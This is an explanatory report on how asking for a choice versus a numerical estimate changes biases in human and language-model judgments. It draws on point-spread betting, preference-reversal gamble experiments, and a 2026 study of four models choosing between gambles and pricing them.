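# Choosing versus estimating: how the form of the question changes the biases of language models

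## Two ways to ask for the same judgment

People can express a judgment as a choice or as a number. Someone comparing two gambles can say which they would rather play or how much each is worth in dollars. A teacher can pick the better of two essays or give each a grade. The two kinds of answer sometimes conflict, and psychologists have studied those conflicts in people for more than fifty years. Researchers now put similar pairs of questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies and researchers use these models to forecast events, stand in for customers in market research and grade the output of other models. For each of these uses, they have to decide whether to ask for a choice or a number.

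Suppose oddsmakers expect the home team to win a game of American football and set the point spread, the margin the favorite must beat for a bet on it to pay, at 6.5. Under the rules in *Beating the House* (2019), a bet on the favorite pays only if the favorite wins by 7 or more, and a bet on the underdog pays if the underdog wins or loses by 6 or fewer. (The half point rules out a tied bet.) A researcher asks a language model which side to bet on, and the model picks the favorite. In a separate call, the researcher asks for the favorite's winning margin, and the model answers 4. A 4-point win would not beat the spread, so the estimate seems to support a bet on the underdog, even though the model picked the favorite.

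The request for a side is a choice task, in which the model picks one of the options offered. The request for a margin is an estimation task, which the model answers with a number, such as a price, a probability, a quantity or a winning margin. The form in which a researcher asks for a judgment is called the elicitation format. Decision theorists usually assume that the format does not affect the ranking of the options, an assumption called procedure invariance. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compare it to the measurement of mass. Comparing two objects on a pan balance should give the same order as weighing them one at a time on a kitchen scale, because each object has a definite mass. The classical theory of preference likewise assumes that people have a definite ranking that any sound method will reveal.

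The principle covers only equivalent procedures, which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (2012) call "strategically equivalent" methods in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*. Whether "which side?" and "by how many points?" are equivalent in that sense depends on exactly what the researcher asked for, and it takes some arithmetic to work out.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the probability of that token is

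P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls how widely the probability spreads. The software then draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the rule is mathematically the same as a model that economists have long applied to human choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility after a random shock to each. The token's score stands in for the utility and the temperature sets the size of the shock.

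Suppose the score for "favorite" exceeds the score for "underdog" by 1, and ignore every other token. At temperature 1, the model picks the favorite in 73% of calls. That share falls to 62% at temperature 2, rises to 88% at temperature 0.5, and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The same scores can therefore produce mixed or unanimous picks, depending on the temperature.

Language models also produce numbers by predicting tokens, often over several steps. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) tracks a model's probabilities over thirty candidate numbers. In one of its prompts, 17 and 15 were nearly tied, and a modest shift in the distribution changed the leading answer from 17 to 15. Both begin with the digit 1, so the outcome depended on the second digit. In this sense, a model's estimate is one draw from a distribution of possible estimates, which can be summarized in more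 than one way. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) treats the distribution's mean, its median and the greedy answer (what the model writes if it takes the most probable token at every step) as separate targets.

The model also can't see its answers from earlier calls unless the researcher includes them in the prompt. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) deliberately left those answers out, giving the model a description of a person's tastes and the items to value in every prompt. In the football example, the model that wrote 4 could not see that it had picked the favorite. A person answering both questions in one sitting could notice the conflict and fix it. Separate calls remove that opportunity, which helps researchers find conflicts but doesn't show whether the model would have fixed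 them in a single conversation.

The last complication is that many current models can write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Providers usually let users adjust how much of this a model does, and we call this control the reasoning setting. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) contains the same forced choice in two wordings. One demands only the letter A or B, while the other tells the model to take its time, reason through the question and then give a letter. The options are identical, but in the second version the final letter depends on everything the model has written before it. Results from a model that had to answer at once may therefore not hold when the same model reasons first.

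### The pick, the probability and the written number

A researcher can record the option the model picked. With some models the researcher can also read the probability behind each option at the moment of the pick. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, give the two records precise definitions. They look for the pivot token, the first token in the reply that settles which option the model is choosing. In "I would choose Pampers", that is the first token of the brand name. The model choice is the option that the pivot token names. The model belief is the set of probabilities over the options at that position, rescaled to sum to one:

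*b*(*j*) = P(*j*) / Σₖ P(*k*), with *k* running over the options on offer.

Sun and Zhang use "belief" only as a label and take no position on whether models believe anything. The rest of this report instead uses "returned probability" to mean the probability a model assigns to each option, as distinct from the option it selects.

The advantage of the second record is clearest when a price changes. Suppose Pampers gets cheaper and the model's probability of choosing it rises from 0.49 to 0.51. If the model always outputs its most probable option, its choice switches from Huggies to Pampers, and the price cut appears to have a large effect. If the probability instead rises from 0.01 to 0.49, the choice stays with Huggies and the price cut appears to have no effect, although the shift in probability is twenty-four times as large.

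Sun and Zhang prove that over many calls at temperature 1 the average returned probability equals the share of calls in which the model picks the option. They also show how much noise the picks add. For any option,

Var(choice) = Var(*b*) + E[*b*(1 − *b*)],

and the last term is the pure lottery of the final draw. To measure it they had OpenAI's GPT-4o shop for diapers, with Huggies at 30 cents apiece and Pampers at sixteen prices from 25 to 40 cents, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. The variance of the picks averaged 0.1109, against 0.0046 for the returned probabilities. To land within 5% of the reference estimate of price sensitivity with 95% confidence, they needed 383 runs per price if they counted picks and 16 if they read probabilities.

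This shortcut is not always available. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of open-weight models directly, but for the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google they had to sample choices repeatedly and infer the scores from those choices. Reasoning makes this harder, because a model may favor one option and then the other before it answers, and the provider may not release the intermediate text. Forcing a one-word answer fixes the position of the pivot token, but when Sun and Zhang tried it, the constraint changed the behavior they were trying to measure by making the model's demand curve steeper.

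A researcher can also ask the model to write out a number, such as a probability. Sun and Zhang reran the diaper study with a prompt that asked GPT-4o for the percentage chance that it would buy each brand. Its stated figure for Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price. When asked to choose, it had picked Pampers almost every time at prices below 30 cents, and its picks had split about evenly at 34 cents. This is one older model and one product, and Sun and Zhang leave the cause open, though they suggest that models, like people, may be unable to articulate the strength of their own preferences. A written percentage can differ from the picks because it comes from a different prompt and a different distribution. Returned probabilities come from the same distribution as the picks, so the two must agree on average when the sampling is unbiased.

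### Bias, inconsistency and noise

When the pick says favorite and the number says 4, three different things may have gone wrong.

Bias is a systematic departure from a standard, which in football prediction is the results of the games. Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a post on a blog by three behavioral scientists, explains that oddsmakers aim for spreads that give each side a 50% chance, but human bettors still tend to pick favorites. A model that picked the favorite in 80 games out of 100, when favorites beat the spread in 50, would have the same bias, though it couldn't be detected from any single game.

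Identifying inconsistency requires no outside standard, because two inconsistent answers cannot both be true, whatever the result of the game. At least one must be wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which. A consistent model can still be badly biased, for example if it always picks the favorite and predicts a blowout.

Noise is variation between repeated calls with the same prompt. If the returned probability for the favorite is 0.55, the model will pick the underdog in 45% of calls, and a researcher who runs each question once may find an apparent conflict that disappears on the next run. Measuring the split by counting picks takes many calls. After 400, the standard error on a 55% share is still about 2.5 percentage points, barely small enough to distinguish it from an even split.

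Ford and colleagues write each answer as the sum of the value implied by the best-fitting single set of preferences, a persistent discrepancy specific to the question, and a random error that averages to zero. Averaging repeated calls shrinks the random error but not the discrepancy. The researchers asked six models for dollar figures in two ways: the most a person would pay for each of two items, and the price change that would make the person indifferent between two offers of those items. After adjustment for the listed prices, the difference between the first two figures should equal the third. With 15 calls per question, between 42% and 88% of the comparisons, depending on the model, showed a gap too large to attribute to noise. Both formats ask for numbers, so the study does not compare numbers with choices. It also has no human data, so it cannot show which figure was closer to what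 the person wanted, or whether the inconsistency is also a bias.

Choices can be inconsistent too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models pick the worse of two moral violations and tested whether the picks formed a ranking. They read the probabilities from the first token, with reasoning off, so random sampling did not affect the results. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way in which the picks failed to form one, in 26 of 30 sets. When they averaged over both orders and all levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets it came from. Averaging is the right way to handle noise, but here it hid a disagreement that was not noise. Before anyone compares a model's pick with its numerical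 estimate, it is worth checking that the pick stays the same when the options are reversed.

### When a pick and a number disagree and both are right

A choice and an estimate can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a favorite will win by 7 points with probability 0.6 and lose by 3 with probability 0.4. Its mean margin is 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.0 points. Against a spread of 3.5, a bettor who looks only at the mean takes the underdog, but the favorite beats that spread 60% of the time.

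The game at the start of this section can work the same way. If the favorite wins by 8 points with probability 0.6 and loses by 2 with probability 0.4, its mean margin is 4.8 − 0.8 = 4 points, yet it beats the 6.5-point spread 60% of the time. A model that assigned these probabilities could correctly pick the favorite, because it is more likely than not to beat the spread, and still correctly predict a margin of 4, because that is the mean.

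*A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2023) proves that the pick depends on the median margin, not the mean. Let *F* be the probability that the favorite fails to beat the spread, and let φ be the profit on a winning one-dollar bet, typically about 91 cents. A bet on the favorite has an expected profit of (1 − *F*)φ − *F*, and a bet on the underdog has *F*φ − (1 − *F*). The favorite is the better bet exactly when *F* is below one half, which means that the spread is smaller than the median margin. In the example, the median is 8 and the spread is 6.5, so the favorite is the better bet.

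A two-outcome game exaggerates the skew of real games, which have many possible scores. But the mean and the median of a distribution can differ by up to one standard deviation, and the margin had a standard deviation of 14.7 points across the 5,412 National Football League games in Dmochowski's data, so a gap of two or three points is mathematically possible. When the home team was favored by 6.5 points, the median margin was about 5.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 to 7.4, so a difference of one or two points in the estimate can change the pick.

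A more accurate estimate can also lead to a worse pick. If the true median is 7 and the spread is 6.5, an estimate of 20 leads to the right bet and an estimate of 6 leads to the wrong one, though 6 is much closer to the median. A model could therefore get better at estimating and worse at picking, or the reverse.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a request for a single-number forecast means little unless it specifies which summary is wanted or how the forecast will be scored. Reporting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician who knew the process and always reported the true mean with a pessimist who reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly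 lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97) because the distribution was skewed, with a median less than half its mean. People told only to "give your best prediction" may report a mean, a median or the most likely value, and there is no obvious reason to expect a language model to settle on one of these without being told which to use.

The wording of the football question therefore matters a good deal. A reader may take "By how many points will the favorite win?" to assume that the favorite does win, and on that reading the right answer in the example is 8. A researcher who wants a number that has to be consistent with the pick can ask for the median, the margin that the favorite is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. If the model then answers 4, at least half of the outcomes lie at or below 4, so the favorite has at most an even chance of winning by 7 or more, and picking the favorite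 against 6.5 contradicts the estimate. The researcher could also ask for the probability that the favorite wins by more than 6.5 points, since any answer below 50% contradicts picking the favorite.

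## What experiments on people found

Bettors pick the stronger team against a point spread more often than the spread justifies. This favorite bias is the human finding closest to the football example. Preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, comes from laboratory experiments and has been studied for longer. Researchers have mostly attributed the favorite bias to how people choose and preference reversal to how they set prices.

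### Why bettors pick favorites

Simmons and Nelson (2006), in *Intuitive Confidence*, explain favorite bias by the order in which thoughts come to mind. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, illustrate the idea with a basketball game between the Toronto Raptors, who have won 35 of their 50 games, and the Orlando Magic, who have won 15 of theirs. Because of this difference, the point spread is set so that a bet on the Raptors succeeds only if they win by more than 10 points.

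A bettor looking at this game first asks who will win, which is an easier question than the one the bet poses. The answer, the Raptors, comes quickly and feels right. The bettor then considers the 10-point spread as a possible reason to change that answer. Whether the answer changes depends on the bettor's confidence in it and the size of the spread. A bettor who feels sure of the Raptors will usually stay with them, while one who was hesitating may switch to the Magic.

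Simmons and Nelson tested this account in 13 studies, with samples that included real bettors and experts. In eight of them, people bet against point spreads they had set themselves. Those who were confident about the winner tended to pick the favorite even against their own spread, while those who were unsure showed no consistent preference. Someone who thinks a 7-point spread makes a game even has no obvious reason to prefer either side at 7 points. They could have a reason if they set the spread at the mean of a skewed distribution, but skew would not easily explain why the preference depended on confidence.

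In the last two studies, the researchers lowered people's confidence by changing irrelevant features of the task, such as the font, and the bias shrank or disappeared. A font carries no information about a game, so this is better evidence that confidence affects the bias than a correlation between confidence and picks would be.

The account also implies that people should pick favorites most often in the games where they name the winner fastest. Walker and colleagues tested this using 44 National Basketball Association games and 248 online participants who had passed a short test on how spreads work. Each participant saw 11 games between unnamed teams, described only by their records and average points scored and allowed. Participants picked the outright winner and the winner against the spread on separate trials, in shuffled order.

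Across the 44 games, the faster people named the winner, the more often they picked the favorite against the spread (the correlation with response time was −0.36). Confidence had a correlation of only 0.19 with picking the favorite, but the games with the most obvious winners also had the largest spreads, which pushed people toward the underdog. With the spread held constant, the published correlations imply a correlation of 0.67 between confidence and picking the favorite, as the theory predicts.

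The study is less informative about the size of the bias. Participants picked favorites 64.4% of the time, but favorites beat the spread in 26 of the 44 games, or 59.1%. Walker and colleagues considered whether people had noticed that favorites were the better bet, and found that the most heavily backed favorites were no more likely to beat the spread than other favorites. This suggests that the picks carried little information about individual games. It doesn't show that favorites overall had only an even chance of beating the spread, and 44 games are too few to determine whether they did.

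### What happens when the spread is unfair to favorites

Favorite bias costs bettors very little when the spread is accurate, because each side then wins half the time. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, derives a formula for a bookmaker's expected profit per dollar staked that makes this clear:

profit = (1 − φ)/2 + 2(1 + φ)(θλ + *c*).

Here φ is again the profit on a winning one-dollar bet, about 91 cents. The first term is the commission the bookmaker earns when the bets balance, about 4.5 cents. θ is the amount by which the favorite's chance of failing to beat the spread exceeds one half, and λ is the amount by which the favorite's share of the money exceeds one half. The last quantity, *c*, is positive when bettors tend to put more money on the side that loses. If the spread is accurate, θ is zero, so θλ adds nothing to the bookmaker's profit, even if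 the public bets only on favorites.

Dmochowski's data on 1,139 Major League Baseball games fit this case. The public leaned heavily toward favorites, but he found no sign that bookmakers had adjusted their prices to exploit this, and their profit was indistinguishable from the ordinary commission. Habitually picking favorites is therefore hardly a mistake in such a market.

In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) used point spreads that put favorites at a disadvantage, which made the habit of picking favorites a mistake. Fans wagered more than $20,000 against these spreads over a full National Football League season. They picked favorites more often than underdogs, even when they knew the spreads were unfair to favorites.

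For example, suppose a favorite's margin follows a normal distribution with a median of 7 points and a standard deviation of 14.7, the figure given earlier for real football games. If someone raises the spread from 7 to 10, the favorite's chance of beating it falls from 50% to about 42%. At the usual odds, a bettor who backs the favorite then loses an average of about 20 cents per dollar bet, instead of 4.5.

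The fans' bias grew as the season went on, even though they could have learned from the results. Simmons and colleagues connect this to how people explained their successes and failures, which reinforced intuitive picks. For example, a bettor who credits wins to good judgment and blames losses on a fumble would see little reason to change.

Fans who estimated the point difference instead of picking a side made predictions that were, in the researchers' words, "unbiased and wiser." According to the intuitive-confidence account, this is because a first thought such as "the Raptors" is enough to pick a side, but estimating a margin takes further thought. *Elephants Weigh More Than…Elephants* (Simmons, 2012) extends the argument to other decisions about whether a quantity is too high or too low, such as whether a product is worth its price or a company's shares cost too much.

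### Were the estimates wiser or just lower?

The estimates may have succeeded only because people give cautious margins, closer to zero than the true ones. When a researcher has raised every spread, the underdog is the better bet, and cautious margins favor the underdog because they fall below the spread.

In the earlier example, the favorites had a median margin of 7 and the spread was raised to 10. A fan who knows nothing about the teams and estimates a margin of 3 for every game will always end up picking the underdog and will be right 58% of the time. An expert who correctly estimates 7 for every game makes the same picks and gets the same score, so we can't tell the two apart by how often their picks are right.

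Lowering the spread to 4 would distinguish the expert from the fan. The expert's estimate of a 7-point win implies a bet on the favorite, which is right 58% of the time. The fan's estimate of a 3-point win still implies a bet on the underdog, which is now right only 42% of the time. A study could therefore separate knowledge from caution by raising some spreads and lowering others. It could also compare the estimated margins with the final scores, which would show that the fan's estimates are 4 points too low on average.

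The 2011 result answers the objection if "unbiased" means that the estimated margins matched the actual margins on average, because then people were not being too cautious in their estimates. If it means only that the estimates showed no bias toward favorites, the objection stands, since overly cautious estimates could produce the same result. The result is good evidence that asking for a margin removes the bias toward favorites, but weaker evidence that people who estimate know more about the games than people who pick.

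If people estimate spreads that are too small, that would also change what the earlier studies show about people betting against their own spreads. Someone who sets the spread at 3 points for a team that is really 7 points better is right to bet on that team at 3, even though the bet conflicts with their estimate, because the estimate is too low.

People's estimates are not always too cautious, either. In *Goal-line oracles*, a study of soccer predictions, participants forecast each team's expected goals, a statistic that measures how many goals a team's chances were worth. They overestimated the strong "big-6" clubs and underestimated the rest, even though the task involved no spread and no side to pick. Asking for a number may remove the shortcut that Simmons and Nelson describe, but it cannot correct a mistaken view of how good the teams are.

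Simmons also applied the research in a contest at the Wharton School, which he recounts on Data Colada. The contestants made 239 predictions against the spread over 16 weeks of a football season. All of his colleagues picked significantly more favorites than underdogs. Simmons ignored his own impressions and followed a statistical model that rates each team in points. The difference between two teams' ratings is the expected margin on a neutral field. If one team is rated 8.5 points above average and the other 8, the first is expected to win by half a point.

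Simmons won with a method that estimated a margin and compared it with the spread. But he also had an advantage that estimation alone doesn't provide, because the makers of his model had built it to outperform the oddsmakers on an identifiable subset of games. The contest therefore demonstrates his colleagues' bias well, but it is a poor test of whether they would have done better by estimating margins themselves.

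### The favorite-longshot bias is a different finding

Gamblers also show a favorite-longshot bias, which is different from favorite bias despite the similar name. It concerns the returns on bets at different odds. Racetrack bets have no point spread, and a bet on an unlikely horse pays more if the horse wins. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) report that bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lose about 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for random bets and 5.5% for betting on the favorite in every race.

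Racetrack bettors therefore undervalue favorites, at least relative to long shots, whereas bettors facing a point spread pick favorites too often. The same person could do both. A spread is meant to make the two sides equally likely to win the bet, while racetrack odds give the long shot a higher payoff but leave it unlikely to win.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the bias. Some think bettors enjoy risk, and others think bettors overweight small probabilities. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) attributes the bias to racetracks that mislead uninformed bettors by suggesting inflated probabilities for long shots.

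The pattern is not universal either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades on Polymarket, where people buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, but the margin of error on that loss included zero. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. In sports, cheap contracts made money. Testing whether a language model picks too many favorites against the spread is therefore a poor way to learn whether it would overpay for a long shot, and vice versa.

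### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Whether people in laboratory experiments favor the long shot depends on how the researcher asks. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes the design that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic made famous in 1971. One gamble, the P-bet, offers a high probability of a modest prize, and the other, the D-bet (often written $-bet), offers a low probability of a large prize. For example, the P-bet could be an 80% chance of $10 and the D-bet a 20% chance of $40, each with a mean payoff of $8.

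Participants chose between the two gambles and also priced each one separately. The price was meant to be the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the person considers as good as the gamble. Under most theories of decision-making, a person who prefers the P-bet will both choose it and price it higher. A substantial proportion of participants instead chose the P-bet but priced the D-bet higher. The opposite conflict, choosing the D-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, was rare. If people had merely been equally careless about both gambles, the two conflicts should have been about equally common.

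People might name high prices as a bargaining tactic. To guard against this, researchers often use a procedure in which the participant "owns" a gamble and states the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the participant sells the gamble for the amount offered. Otherwise, the participant plays the gamble. The stated price affects whether the sale happens but not the amount paid, so exaggerating it can only make participants miss sales they would have wanted.

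The reversals persisted when Lichtenstein and Slovic later ran a version for gamblers, with a dealer, chips and a roulette wheel, and used this selling procedure for the prices. In their 1979 experiments, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott found that, contrary to their expectations, stronger incentives and stricter controls neither eliminated nor greatly reduced the reversals. Many later studies have also found reversals.

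### Is the price or the choice at fault?

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added choices between each gamble and a sure amount of money to find out which answer in a reversal is inconsistent with the others. Suppose a person chooses the P-bet over the D-bet, prices the D-bet at $12 and the P-bet at $7, and is then offered a sure $9 as an alternative to each bet. If the person takes the $9 over the D-bet, the $12 price was too high, judged by the person's own choices. If the person takes the P-bet over the $9, the $7 price was too low.

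A third possibility is that the person prefers the D-bet to $9, $9 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the D-bet. No ranking could produce this circle of choices, but the prices would accurately reflect how the person compares each bet with money. Some theories allow such circles, and under those theories a reversal involves no pricing error.

Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause was overpricing of the D-bet, with some underpricing of the P-bet. Circular choices accounted for perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect. Loomes and Pogrebna have reservations about the evidence because participants in that study were paid according to which gamble they had priced higher, so only the order of the prices affected their pay. A person who wrote $12 and $7 had no financial reason to prefer those numbers to $9 and $8, so it is risky to call either price too high or too low.

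Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by scale compatibility. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so a question about price draws attention to the prize, and the $40 counts for more than it would in a choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested a related process, a form of anchoring in which people start from the prize and adjust downward too little. In a direct choice, people may pay more attention to the chance of winning, which favors the P-bet.

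Loomes and Pogrebna estimated how much people valued a gamble without asking them to state a value. They gave people repeated choices between the gamble and various sure amounts. Someone might always take the gamble over the smallest amounts, never take it over the largest, and sometimes take it over those in between. The amount at which the person would take the gamble half the time serves as its value.

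When Loomes and Pogrebna used values inferred in this way, the classic reversals largely disappeared, and those that remained were small. When the same people stated prices directly, the reversals returned strongly. Choices and prices were each fairly consistent among themselves, but not with each other. People also overpriced both kinds of gamble, not just the D-bet.

Their method works best if people make each choice without remembering earlier ones. That is hard to arrange with human participants, but a language model answering in separate calls normally doesn't remember its earlier choices.

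### Difficulty of comparison

Scale compatibility attributes the reversal to attention, while a more recent account starts from the difficulty of comparing options. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, model a person who has stable preferences but receives only a noisy signal of which of two options is better. The signal is less precise when one option is better in one respect and worse in another, as when a larger prize comes with a smaller chance of winning.

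In a direct choice between two gambles, this noise causes mistakes in both directions but no systematic bias. A person can also price a gamble by going down a list of sure amounts, from zero to the prize, and saying which ones are better than the gamble. If these comparisons are difficult, the noise biases the price toward the middle of the list.

The D-bet, a 20% chance of $40, and the P-bet, an 80% chance of $10, both have a mean payoff of $8. The middle of the payoff range is $20 for the D-bet and $5 for the P-bet. Suppose a person values both bets at $8 but gives the middle a weight of one fifth when pricing them. They would price the D-bet at 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = $10.40 and the P-bet at 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = $7.40, a difference of $3 even though they don't prefer the D-bet.

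Shubatt and Yang also tested the prediction that using a different unit of value would remove the reversals. Participants valued each gamble by stating a probability of winning that would make another option equally good, instead of naming a sum of money. The overall discrepancy between choices and valuations disappeared. The same happened for payments at different dates when people answered with delays instead of dollars.

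Scale compatibility also predicts a change when the answer is a probability, because attention should move from the prizes to the chances, so these results don't rule it out. The case for the newer account rests more on its breadth and on direct evidence that difficult comparisons produce unstable choices. Shubatt and Yang found that people were 15 percentage points more likely to give inconsistent answers to the same question in problems with the hardest tradeoffs than in those with the easiest. The account fits price lists better than experiments in which people name any price, because applying it to those experiments requires assuming a range of prices that people have in mind.

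### Could noise alone produce the reversals?

If one format is noisier than the other, even stable preferences can produce more conflicts in one direction than the other. For example, a person who always prefers the P-bet might choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 60% of the time, because pricing is the harder task. If the errors are independent, this person will make the classic reversal, choosing the P-bet but pricing the D-bet higher, 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the time. The opposite conflict will occur only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of the time.

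In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out which combinations of choices and valuations are consistent with stable preferences. Their basic condition for a single person is that he or she favors the same gamble more than half the time in both formats. The 90% and 60% above meet this condition, but a person who usually chose the P-bet and usually priced the D-bet higher would not. Groups are harder to judge because people differ in both their preferences and their noise, and group averages can hide those differences.

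The researchers applied their tests to 323 earlier experiments. Across these and a second collection of 424, between 70% and 80% showed the familiar pattern of people choosing the safer gamble more often than their valuations implied. But only 20% of the 323 differed from what stable preferences allow by more than chance would explain, even under the strictest assumptions about noise.

Tests on group averages miss many real discrepancies, which weakens this defense of stable preferences. The second collection had choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more sensitive test. Assuming that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 data sets. But the discrepancies had no consistent direction. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the data sets and when stating a value in the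 other half.

Whether people were more cautious in their choices or their valuations depended on the kind of gamble. When they chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes, they tended to be more cautious than their valuations implied. When the gamble had three outcomes, their valuations tended to be more cautious than their choices. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that choosing makes people avoid risk and pricing makes them seek it. Noise alone also seems unlikely to explain the findings, since Loomes and Pogrebna still found strong reversals in stated prices after using repeated choices to allow for noise.

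## Experiments that ask models to choose between options and to price them

The most direct test of preference reversal in language models is a 2026 experiment in which a researcher made 25,920 calls to four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researcher preregistered the design before collecting the answers and described the results in a forum post. The models often followed the classic human pattern of choosing the P-bet, which offers a likelier but smaller prize, while putting a higher price on the D-bet.

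For each pair of gambles, the researcher asked the model in three separate calls to choose between the gambles, to set a selling price for the P-bet, and to set a selling price for the D-bet. In some of the 28 pairs, the two gambles had nearly the same mean payoff, and in the rest one had a modest advantage. Another eight pairs served as dominance checks, in which one gamble was plainly better.

The main prompt format gave the probabilities as decimals, a second gave them as fractions, and a third used decimals but framed the question in terms of owning the gambles. The researcher asked each of the four models every question ten times at each of two reasoning settings, the lowest and the highest. With 36 pairs, three questions per pair and three formats, this makes up the 25,920 calls.

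Choices and prices rarely disagreed on the dominance checks, so the models could compare gambles well enough when one was simply better. The disagreements appeared when a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning.

### Measuring reversals across separate calls

Each person in a reversal experiment chooses between two gambles and prices both, so it is possible to count how many people contradict themselves. Choices and prices from separate calls to a model can't be paired this way, so the researcher compared how often the model favored each gamble when choosing and when pricing.

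Let *c* be the share of calls in which the model chooses the P-bet. Let *v* be the probability that a randomly drawn price for the P-bet is higher than a randomly drawn price for the D-bet, counting a tie as half. If we draw one choice and one pair of prices at random, the probability that they conflict is

inconsistency = *c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

The first term is the human pattern, choosing the P-bet and pricing the D-bet higher. The second is the opposite conflict.

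Suppose a model chooses the P-bet in eight calls out of ten, so *c* is 0.8. It prices the D-bet higher 60% of the time, the P-bet higher 30% and the two equally 10%. Counting ties as half, *v* is 0.35. The inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

Noise alone can produce a high inconsistency score. A model that answers at random in both formats has *c* = *v* = 0.5 and an inconsistency of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, even though it favors the P-bet equally often in both. The researcher therefore also calculated a lower bound, |*c* − *v*|, which is the least conflict possible under any matching of choices with prices. This bound is zero for the random model. In the example, 80% of the choices but only 35% of the price comparisons favor the P-bet, so at least 45% of the matches must combine a choice of the P-bet with a higher price for the D-bet.

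These are the averages across the four models in the main prompt format:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the P-bet, priced the D-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the D-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

At both settings, at least four-fifths of the conflicts were in the same direction as in humans. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency by 17.7 percentage points but the lower bound by only 7.1. Most of the improvement came from the part of the score that noise could explain, which fell from 14.2 points to 3.6. Reasoning seems to have made the models' answers steadier but done much less to make their choices and prices agree.

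Inconsistency fell in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. The models also wrote about ten times as much visible text at the highest settings, which could account for some of the change. But Gemini improved while writing slightly less.

### Are these real reversals?

The lower bound is estimated from ten answers per question. If a model chose and priced at random, chance differences between *c* and *v* would still produce an estimated bound of about 16 points on average. But those differences would favor each direction equally, so chance doesn't explain why the human pattern exceeded the opposite one by 29 points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest.

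Unequal noise is harder to rule out. O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that a person with stable preferences can produce mostly one kind of conflict if pricing is noisier than choosing. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet 82% of the time and prices it higher 53% of the time. It favors the P-bet in both formats, yet it produces the human pattern 39% of the time and the opposite conflict 10% of the time. These rates nearly match the averages at the lowest reasoning setting, so those averages are compatible with stable preferences. Stronger evidence would be a count of the pairs in which a model usually chose the P-bet but usually priced the D-bet higher.

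Ties can also make an indifferent model look inconsistent. A model might calculate that both gambles have a mean payoff of $8, price both at $8, and always choose the P-bet because it is safer. Then *c* is 1 and *v* is 0.5, so the inconsistency and the lower bound are both 50%, all in the human direction. But the model may be indifferent and have used safety only to break the tie. The researcher treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, and the gambles' largest prizes ranged from $10.04 to $32.65, so ties are a real possibility in the pairs with nearly equal means.

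Some evidence suggests that newer models behave this way. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They estimated the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the safe option. For GPT-5.6, this was 9.49 tokens. The model chose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens, but it chose a sure 10 tokens over the gamble, which is also worth 10 tokens on average.

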